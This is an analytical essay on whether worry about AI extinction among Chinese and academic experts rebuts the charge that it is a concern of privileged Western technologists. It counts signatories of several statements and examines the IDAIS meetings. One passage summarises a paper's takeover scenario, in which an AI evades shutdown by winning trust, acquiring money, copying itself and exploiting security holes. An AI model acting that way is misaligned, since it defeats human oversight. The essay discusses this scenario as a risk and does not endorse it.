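# Does concern among Chinese, other non-Western and academic experts answer the charge that fear of AI catastrophe is a worry of privileged technologists?

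## The privilege charge and the reply that experts elsewhere worry too

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. For a long time, it was discussed mostly by specialists and in science fiction. Governments began to take it up in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, as did executives of the companies that build AI.

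The executives' names fed an argument that critics had been making for some years. They say that concern about AI catastrophe comes from the social position of wealthy, mostly Western technologists and not from good evidence (the privilege charge). Their opponents answer that social position cannot explain the concern, because experts in other countries and outside industry share it (the breadth reply).

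Two experts who say they fear an AI catastrophe can have quite different events in mind. A catastrophe is very large harm, up to and including extinction. *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* grades bad events by how many people they affect, how severely and for how long, and reserves "existential" for those that rank highest on all three. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, ties extinction most directly to loss of control. A very capable system whose goals differ from ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get round it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued instead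 that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to do whatever a rogue AI might, and much sooner.

### What the critics claim

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, gave the charge its best-known form in a June 2016 New York Times essay, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". In a passage that the blog Boing Boing quoted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were "affluent white men", and that for them, perhaps, the biggest threat was an artificially intelligent apex predator. For people who already face marginalization or bias, Crawford wrote, the threats are here. Biased software was already in use in sentencing, hiring and policing. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in Nature, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the real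 risks of systems in use.

Critics still make the charge much as they did ten years ago. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as the main visionaries of human-level AI and calls them "overwhelmingly Western, male, and technocratic". Thelot compares their story with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end times and finds the same plot, from prophecy through tribulation to paradise. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The charge also comes from outside the West. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction. An analysis on the site of Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, treats "existential risks"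 as an American phrase that draws attention to Silicon Valley.

These texts conflate three claims that need different evidence. The demographic claim is that only privileged technologists worry about AI catastrophe. The explanatory claim is that they worry because of their position. The priority claim is that their worry draws attention away from harms to others. Crawford's few sentences contain something of each, though her "perhaps" hedges the explanatory claim.

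The claim that privilege explains fear of AI catastrophe comes in several versions, which do not all apply to the same people. One version is about standpoint, and holds that people who do not face ordinary dangers are left to worry about exotic ones. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker pointed out that most people in the tech industry need not fear that a sexist or ableist algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan.

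Another version of the charge is that fear of catastrophe serves AI companies' interests. Ryan Calo, the law professor who had written with Crawford, argued in Undark in 2023 that a hypothetical threat costs these companies far less to address than the harms they are causing now, and that "doomsaying is great marketing." He knew many of the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, however, and thought most of them sincere. The Nation was harsher that year, calling the turn to existential threats a sleight of hand.

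Thelot's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar but more secular case about culture, based on two essays by the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Thelot reads the essays as addressing all of humanity while carrying the American tech industry's assumptions about which risks are most salient.

### The reply in print

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to write the 2023 extinction statement and gather its signatures, gave an early version of this reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME. They answered the suspicion of an industry ploy by saying that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. The month before, in *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) had responded to a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which complained that a "homogeneous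 group" of executives and technologists dominated the debate. They countered that the worried community included many leading scientists from academia as well as industry. Both had a stake of their own, having held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The Chinese half of the reply draws on the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), invited meetings of Chinese and Western scientists held since 2023, and on writing such as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which profiles three prominent researchers who have been vocal about safety and get little Western coverage. Senator Bernie Sanders brought the reply to the US Senate in April 2026 by hosting a panel, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and two Western ones. Sanders told the audience that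 leading scientists "all over the world" were warning of an existential threat. The privilege charge is hard to apply to Sanders, who attributed the privilege to the people building AI, complaining that the richest people in the world are building "a runaway train with no brakes".

Within days, Bender and Hanna (2026) responded in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype. They asked what had happened to all the scientists who think the idea of AI catastrophe is nonsense. Maréchal noted that every panelist was a man. Hanna added that all of them, including Sanders and the Chinese panelists, belonged to their country's majority ethnic group, but conceded that this was "a bit of an assumption" about the Chinese panelists.

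The description here no longer includes "Western", but it still includes sex and majority status. That revision is fair if the complaint was always about insulation from everyday harm, because a senior professor in Beijing may be as well insulated as one in Boston. But it makes the charge harder to test, because almost any expert whom a senator invites to speak will have some advantage over someone denied a loan by an algorithm.

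### What would count against each claim

The claim that only privileged technologists fear AI catastrophe is easy to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough and there are several. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and reports that high-level figures from China's AI community signed the 2023 extinction statement.

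Few critics write that only privileged technologists fear AI catastrophe, though. Crawford wrote of the loudest voices, Thelot of the primary visionaries, and Nature's editors of who dominates the conversation. Schneier on Security (2023) likewise describes doomsaying as "boosted by a class of tech elite" with the power to shape debate. These claims concern what share of the worried are privileged technologists and how much attention they get. To answer them, the reply that experts elsewhere worry too needs counts and some measure of who gets heard, and a name from Beijing far down a list provides little of either.

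The explanatory claim is harder to refute, because it fails only if the added experts lack the position that supposedly produces the worry and did not adopt the view from people in that position. Whether they lack it depends on which version of the claim a critic has in mind. Chinese scientists are a good test of the cultural version, since few of them grew up with the Book of Revelation's account of the end of the world. Their nationality is very weak evidence against the standpoint version. A better test would be someone who worries about extinction and could also lose a job or be denied parole because of a biased system. Academics without company pay are the obvious test of the interest version, but Calo had already extended it to them, predicting donations for computer science labs "willing to speak the language of longtermism" (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's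 choices).

As for whether the concern is borrowed, Western arguments clearly reach Chinese readers. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources about four recent Western essays and reports urgent, credible summaries. Sanders's panel was covered similarly. This is evidence about media in 2026, not about how senior scientists formed their views years earlier. The early date of those views does not establish independence either, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set out the modern case, appeared in 2014, before the late-2010s group that Carnegie describes. But a computer scientist who reads Bostrom's case in translation, checks it against long experience of building such systems and finds it sound has added a judgment, while one who signs because a respected colleague signed has added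 very little.

The claim that privilege explains the fear can also be tested against privileged technologists who don't share it. Larry Page, the Google cofounder, whose fortune Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) put at about $120 billion, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, co-written by a Google vice president, rates extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely. A 2023 letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *Existential Risk?*, expresses respect for the scientists who signed the extinction statement but professes not to understand how AI could wipe anyone out. Wealth and rank in the industry evidently do not produce the fear by themselves. A critic can answer, as Thelot more or less does, that the optimists and the doomers are telling one story with two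 endings. But then privilege explains an interest in superintelligence, and something else has to explain why some privileged technologists are frightened and others are not.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if privilege fully explained why technologists fear AI catastrophe, it would not follow that AI is safe. A landlord may fear fire only because he owns the building, but his reason for worrying doesn't affect whether the wiring is faulty. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a belief because of its source the genetic fallacy.

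The source of a warning does matter when people rely on someone's word instead of checking the argument, as most readers of a signed statement do. A listener should multiply the prior odds of the danger by the chance that the expert would voice worry if the danger were real, divided by the chance that the expert would voice it if the danger were not. With made-up numbers, an expert who would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not triples the odds. If wealth or career would bring on the warning with probability 0.6 either way, the ratio is 1 and the warning should not change the odds, leaving the listener with the prior odds and whatever the arguments are worth. Normally, then, the claim that wealth or career explains the worry can at most cancel the expert's testimony, and gives no reason to think the danger smaller than it seemed before anyone spoke.

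Price and Connelly draw a similar rule from the Challenger disaster. In 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the space shuttle's booster seals, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. Price and Connelly argue that well-designed safety procedures filter out attacks on a messenger's character and motives unless these bear on the credibility of the advice. That exception leaves room for much of the privilege charge. The two admit that the parallel is loose, because the Thiokol engineers had designed the system they were warning about, while nobody had yet built the kind of AI in question. They also note that people whose interests a warning threatens have their own reasons to disrespect the messenger. Suspicion of motives therefore applies equally to a sceptic with shares in an AI company.

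### The claim about attention

The reply that experts elsewhere worry too does little to answer the claim that other harms deserve priority. If worry about extinction uses up money and legislative time, it does so no matter who is worried, and eminent signatures from Beijing may make it use up more. Lazar and colleagues argued that other harms are as important and much more urgent, though they never denied that the risk might be real. Richards and colleagues, in the article with the Google vice president, argue that attention is finite because governments pass only so many laws a year. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that licensing rules written with catastrophe in mind may favour the large laboratories over smaller rivals.

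There is some evidence about attention that could answer this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, and participants remained much more worried about the present harms. This is strong evidence against the idea that individual readers can hold only one fear at a time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation, which is where most critics locate the damage.

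Brauner and Chan argue instead that the two kinds of harm share causes, so work on one can help with the other. They cite a health system's algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in, and so allocated too little care to Black patients. Nobody had intended that, and people who fear loss of control are also worried about a failure to make systems do what their designers intend.

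The evidence about institutions is thinner. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found little in them about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is consistent with the priority claim but does not establish it, because papers chosen for their focus on existential risk cannot show what the same researchers and funders would otherwise have paid attention to.

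## Counting the non-Western and academic signatories

Counting signatures is one way to check whether Western technologists dominate the worry about AI catastrophe. The 2023 extinction statement is the easiest list to count, because the Center for AI Safety prints each signatory's position beside the name. The names are probably genuine, since the centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But counting them requires several decisions, some of which can double or halve the result.

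### The first fifty names and the rest

Seven of the first fifty signatories displayed by the Center for AI Safety (14 per cent) work outside the West. Four have academic posts in Beijing: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan at Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jianyi Zhang at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The other three are Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics company HTC; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister; and Albert Efimov, chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. None of the fifty works in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

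Those last three are debatable. HTC is a Taiwanese company, so Graylin could be counted under Taiwan or China, and a technology executive's signature is weak evidence against a charge about technologists. Tang's government is politically close to Washington. People have long disagreed about whether Russia is part of the West. Counting only academics in mainland China leaves four names, or 8 per cent.

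Counting by origin or training gives a different answer. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, grew up in Zimbabwe and took a first degree there, so the fifty include an African by birthplace but none by employer. Dawn Song of Berkeley took a first degree at Tsinghua. Counting by training would move Ya-Qin Zhang the other way, since his doctorate is from an American university. The cultural version of the charge depends on upbringing, so Manyika is a counterexample to it. He is also just the sort of person critics have in mind when they make the interest version, which depends on the employer. The lists give only posts, so other people can most easily check a count by employer.

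A 2024 copy of the longer list has about 690 names, and its make-up is quite different.

| | First fifty names | Longer list (about 690) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in mainland China | 5 (10%) | 9 (about 1%) |
| Posts in Africa | 0 | 6 |
| Posts in South Asia | 0 | 6 |
| Posts in Latin America | 0 | 11 |
| All posts in Asia (without Israel), Africa, Latin America or Russia | 7 (14%) | 58 (about 8%) |
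| Academic posts | 22 (44%) | about 56% |
| Company posts | 21 (42%) | about 30% |

The longer list also has doubtful cases. The nine posts counted as mainland Chinese include Graylin's and that of a researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who may be based anywhere. Jason Hickey, head of Google's research lab in Accra, counts as African under this rule, although Google is Californian. A Brazilian diplomat at the consulate in San Francisco counts as Latin American. Three of the 58 teach law or philosophy in Hong Kong. Excluding Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, on the view that "non-Western" should mean something other than "Asian", reduces the 58 to 41, about 6 per cent.

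At launch the Chinese share was even smaller. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhan and Zeng, among more than 370 signatories, which is under 1 per cent. Either Graylin and Jianyi Zhang signed later or TechNode missed them, but adding both would still give no more than 1.4 per cent.

The top of the list looks more international than the whole because its order is not random. Five of the seven signatories with non-Western posts are listed together, at places 15 to 19. A random shuffle of the fifty names would produce a run that long about once in 2,300 tries. The five may have signed as a batch through a common contact, but the run of famous names just above them suggests that the centre chose the order, and a campaign has an obvious reason to show its breadth early. A reader who stops at the fiftieth name will overestimate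 the share of signatories working in China by a factor of nearly eight and miss all 23 people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America. Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, missed the shorter display by one place. He is fiftieth in the 2024 copy, but the display has the centre's own director, Dan Hendrycks, in that position.

None of this shows that Chinese scientists are unworried, because a San Francisco nonprofit circulated the one-sentence statement in English and outsiders do not know whom it asked. The count shows only that the 2023 list is weak support for the reply that many experts elsewhere worry too.

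### How many are academics

The reply is stronger on academics, though not at the top of the list. Of the first fifty signatories, 22 have academic posts, 21 work for companies, and six are in government or nonprofit bodies, if Zeng's academy is counted as a university and Bill Gates's private office as a company. The other signatory, David Silver, lists both University College London and Google DeepMind. Brauner and Chan's claim that most signatories were academics from outside industry is narrowly false for these fifty, but it seems to hold for the longer list.

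Not all of these academics work on AI. The centre labels nearly every signatory either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure", and 15 of the 22 academics at the top have the first label. Four of those 15 are in Beijing, which is the largest share China has under any way of dividing the list. Further down are a professor of art at Wright State University in Ohio and the head of clinical haematology at the University of Cape Town. Neither has an obvious stake in an AI company, so their signatures are decent evidence against the idea that the fear serves the industry, but they are weak evidence on whether the danger is real because neither has obvious expertise in AI. The centre classes two of the six people with posts in Africa as AI scientists, and one of them heads Google's lab.

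### What the sentence asks of a signatory

The statement says only that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority". People who put the chance of extinction at one in two or at one in a hundred can both sign it, since even a small chance of losing everyone is worth a great deal of effort to reduce. The statement gives no date, proposes no policy and doesn't describe how extinction would happen. The centre deliberately kept it short to make a difficult worry easier to voice, and a short text also gives potential signatories less to object to.

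The statement may not even commit a signatory to believing in the risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whose blog carried the complaint about a tech elite boosting talk of doom, is on the list. He said in June 2023 that he did not think AI threatened human extinction, and that he had read the sentence as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war among problems worth taking seriously. That is a generous reading, given that the sentence mentions "extinction", but Schneier is a careful person. The Center for AI Safety has since retitled the page, so people who signed a "Statement on AI Risk" now appear under a *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

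### A paper that says much more

People who co-author a scientific paper commit themselves to far more than one sentence. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in Science in May 2024) describes how a catastrophe might happen. Training rewards only approximate what developers want, so a capable autonomous system may end up pursuing something else. To avoid being stopped, it could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit security holes. It might not need to do any of this, because companies and armies under competitive pressure may hand over important roles and cut back on expensive human checks. The paper warns that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

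The paper also calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It says governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appear, and developers should have to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Still, it gives no probability of extinction. It urges readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical domains within this decade or the next, and it acknowledges that researchers do not agree on exactly how the extreme risks arise.

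The Chinese presence on this paper is substantial. Four of the 25 authors (16 per cent) are at Chinese universities: Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Ya-Qin Zhang; the policy scholar Xue Lan; and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law. They signed an argument and not just a statement of priority, which makes the paper better evidence than the longer list of 2023. But somebody chose the 25 authors, so the 16 per cent reflects who was invited and not how common the view is in China. No author lists a post in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

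The paper also shows that a count of university posts can conceal ties to industry. All but one of its authors give a university affiliation, but the acknowledgments disclose company ties for seven of them. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after the paper was written. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell co-founded companies, Dawn Song is president of one, and Gillian Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023.

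Song and Hadfield are also among the 22 academics at the top of the 2023 statement. So are Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google the month the statement came out, Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Peter Norvig, a longtime research director at Google. At least five of the 22 therefore have past or present industry work, and checking all their biographies would probably turn up more. This work does not necessarily disqualify them, since Hinton gave up his job and a policy adviser does not have the same financial stake as a founder with shares. But the label "academic" shows only that a signatory listed a university affiliation.

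### Red lines

The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* have the widest geographical spread. Its organisers launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The "red lines" are international prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced signatures from more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations, and the campaign now claims more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations.

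The call's page displays 65 people. Ten are from outside the West, counting former presidents and ministers under the country they governed. They are Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xue from China, Tang from Taiwan, a former president each from Colombia and Peru, a former minister from Argentina, and two Nigerians, one an adviser to the education minister and the other head of a digital-rights group. A looser rule adds a few more, such as Maria Ressa, who runs a news site in the Philippines and teaches at Columbia. The share is therefore between 15 and 20 per cent and, unusually, includes people from Africa and Latin America. The organisations include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese AI company Z.ai, Gambia Participates, the Center for Media Research in Nepal and a network of Bangladeshi radio charities (listed twice). French and American safety groups organised the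 call, and many of the smaller endorsing groups exist to work on AI risk, so their support is unsurprising.

This breadth comes with a looser text. The call urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and does not mention extinction. It lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights abuses, and adds that many experts expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult. It endorses no specific red line, leaving those to scientists and diplomats. Someone who cares only about surveillance or only about loss of control could therefore sign it in good conscience.

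Kate Crawford, who gave the privilege charge its best-known form in 2016, is among the 65 signatories. She could have signed without changing her mind, because the call includes the harms she had accused the loudest voices of neglecting, so a tally of worried experts that counted her as a convert could be wrong. A call that both sides can sign is good news for anybody who wants a treaty, but it is weak evidence that experts worldwide fear extinction, even though Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue have each expressed that sort of worry elsewhere, partly through the IDAIS meetings.

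### The call to prohibit superintelligence

A month later, the Future of Life Institute launched a much larger campaign with a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Extinction appears only in a context note above the statement, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

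Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* counted more than 800 signatories at the launch, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Most of the signatories named in the news were not scientists. The institute's own release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

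The signatories vary widely in politics and religion. Bannon and Rice, for example, agree on very little, and neither builds AI. But the signatories vary less in wealth and access, and nearly all the prominent ones are American or European, apart from a few Chinese names.

Signatories also interpreted the demand differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building it immoral as well as dangerous, but a moral objection is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

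The signature totals cannot be used to work out what share of the experts are Chinese or academic. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures. A stored copy of the statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's index of open letters gives 134,015. Numbers of that size measure a campaign's reach among the public. They do not support the remark by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "experts want to ban it". Some experts do, but a list of volunteers cannot show what the others think.

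Adding the lists together would make the count less accurate, because many of the same people signed more than one. Academics at institutions in mainland China account for four of the first fifty names on the 2023 statement, four on the Science paper, four of the 65 on the red-lines call, and two in press coverage of the superintelligence statement. That makes fourteen appearances by seven people, including four by Ya-Qin Zhang and three by Yao. A fuller search would turn up more names, such as Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, who is well down the longer 2023 list. But Zhang, Yao, Zeng and Xue make most of the appearances, so the four documents don't represent four separate bodies of Chinese opinion.

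### The statements of 2026

The largest expert statement of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry. It appeared on 28 July and is open to employees of leading AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They particularly fear that AI systems will design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

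*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list from the first day, recorded 1,134 signatories, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Of the first-day signatories, 267 were anonymous, so nearly a quarter of that list cannot be coded by country. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) named ten employers, nearly all of them American. The exceptions included the French company Mistral but no Chinese company.

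The statement is impressive evidence of concern, since these people know the systems well and are asking for a brake on their own work, but it counts against the claim that the concern is broad. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that company founders and chief scientists now championed a cause once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. A critic who thinks that talk of catastrophe serves the companies can cite that as support, though a company seeking only publicity would have little reason to want a mechanism that could stop it.

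Two other statements drew on different people. "We Must Act Now", released on 13 July, has more than 200 signatories, including economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates, but according to CMS (2026), a law firm, its warning is about the economic effects of advanced AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from March, is endorsed by the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and a number of religious and family groups. Their members include people who could easily lose work to AI, so the declaration comes closer than any list of professors to the people the debate is accused of ignoring. But many of the endorsers are American, the declaration is about keeping humans in charge, and a union's endorsement doesn't show how many of its members fear extinction.

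## How the International Dialogues on AI Safety choose and bring together their signatories

IDAIS gathers signatures from people it invites to a meeting, whereas an open letter takes them from anyone who responds. A few dozen people meet for two to four days, agree on a text and publish it under their names. There have been five such meetings since October 2023, and leading Chinese scientists have signed every text. The reply that experts elsewhere also worry about AI catastrophe relies heavily on those signatures, so it matters who runs and funds the meetings and what the participants agree to.

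### Conveners, organisers and money

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting. FAR.AI, in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), described one of their purposes as preventing worst-case outcomes from AI, including human extinction. The two Chinese conveners had therefore accepted this subject before anyone drafted a statement. Zhang had signed the 2023 extinction statement five months before the meeting.

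Western nonprofits did most of the practical work. FAR.AI, an American research group, organised and facilitated the first meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions. In *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI credits Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop that meeting. They went on to found the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project within FAR.AI and had become an independent nonprofit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board. The forum's staff are not neutral about the danger, since its *Our mission* commits them to minimising "extreme AI risks".

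Chinese institutions have co-hosted some of the meetings as well as attending them. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the second meeting. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the fourth. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, was the partner in Venice, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative was the partner in London.

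The known grants come from American foundations. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, reports two grants to the Safe AI Forum totalling $1,167,513. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended both under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. IDAIS says that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which counts against the idea that the meetings are an industry ploy. But both foundations' money comes from technology fortunes, one made at Facebook and the other at Hewlett-Packard, which gives some support to the suspicion that rich technologists are setting the agenda.

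Heide knew that the source of the money could damage a meeting like this. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to organising such events, discusses the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Those conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. The guide recommended funders with no ties to a political party and no fixed line on China. The IDAIS funders arguably meet that standard, but it was meant to guard against national and party bias, not to reassure someone who thinks that technology money favours exotic dangers over everyday ones.

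### The guest list

The same guide gives the best public indication of how the organisers think about invitations. It came out on the day that CHAI published the first IDAIS statement, and one of its three authors went on to run the series. But the guide does not set out IDAIS's own rules, and its authors said they had limited experience of such events.

Guest and colleagues had in mind a meeting about catastrophic or existential risks from AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. They wanted people from American and Chinese institutions, mostly with technical training and none representing a government. Good participants would be keen to improve AI safety, ready to look beyond official positions, and well connected to the groups the organisers hoped to influence. Their guide also suggested mixing people who were hawkish about the other country with people who were dovish. It did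 not suggest inviting people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

That advice is sensible for a working meeting, since three days spent arguing about whether the danger exists would leave little time to discuss how to reduce it. But it produces a very poor sample of opinion. If organisers choose people who are concerned and well connected, the signatories' concern doesn't show how many of their colleagues share it.

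The guide also helps explain why some countries are missing. It favours inviting guests from third countries, partly to make the meetings feel less like a contest between two powers. But it notes that most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, so inviting their researchers could make a meeting feel skewed against China. It adds that guests from neutral countries might have less relevant backgrounds. On the first four IDAIS lists, every signatory based outside North America, Europe and mainland China is in Singapore, so none has a post in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

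### How the guests write and sign a text

Participants usually draft the statement first and show it to powerful people afterwards. In Beijing they spent the first day on technical and policy talks and agreed on a text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Venice meeting followed the same order, with former heads of state in the audience. In Shanghai the scientists again took their text to Chinese officials and executives.

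Outsiders cannot see who proposed a sentence or who resisted it. Guest and colleagues recommended that participants be free to use what they heard but not to reveal who said it. They also suggested that facilitators supply technical findings and policy ideas, and hand a deadlocked question to a smaller group to find wording everyone could accept. A text made this way may contain only what every signatory believes, or it may include sentences that some only tolerated.

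Some of the policy ideas were already in circulation before the guests met. The guide listed licences for the most advanced training runs, safety tests before release and tracking of large computing clusters, all taken from proposals already prominent in AI governance. The signatories of the first IDAIS statement called for the registration of powerful models, independent audits and the monitoring of large data centres. They also asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same fraction that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed that month in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. All four of its co-authors from Chinese universities later signed the Shanghai statement. The statements and the paper are therefore too closely related for one to count as independent confirmation of the other.

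Another reason to publish a joint text, according to Guest and colleagues, was to make it widely known that experts in both the United States and China are worried. Otherwise, each side might neglect safety because it expected the other to do the same. An IDAIS statement partly serves to show that concern is widespread, much like the international names near the top of the 2023 list. The organisers therefore had a reason to seek Chinese signatures, though that doesn't make the signatures any less real.

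A signature doesn't show that someone helped write the statement or attended the meeting. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement but joined the meeting after the scientists had drafted it. Bengio signed the Shanghai statement, but he is not among the eight prominent attendees named in the organisers' account of that meeting, so he may have signed remotely. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but didn't sign, although two of the laboratory's researchers did. He may have disagreed with the statement, or thought it unwise for the head of a government-backed laboratory to sign.

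The organisers also sign. Gleave and Heide are on each of the first four lists of signatories. In Venice, five signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI, and a sixth was the president of the Berggruen Institute. A count of independent experts should exclude these people and treat junior colleagues of the founders with caution. For example, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, who signed in Shanghai, both work in the Tsinghua institute where Yao is dean.

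### What they signed

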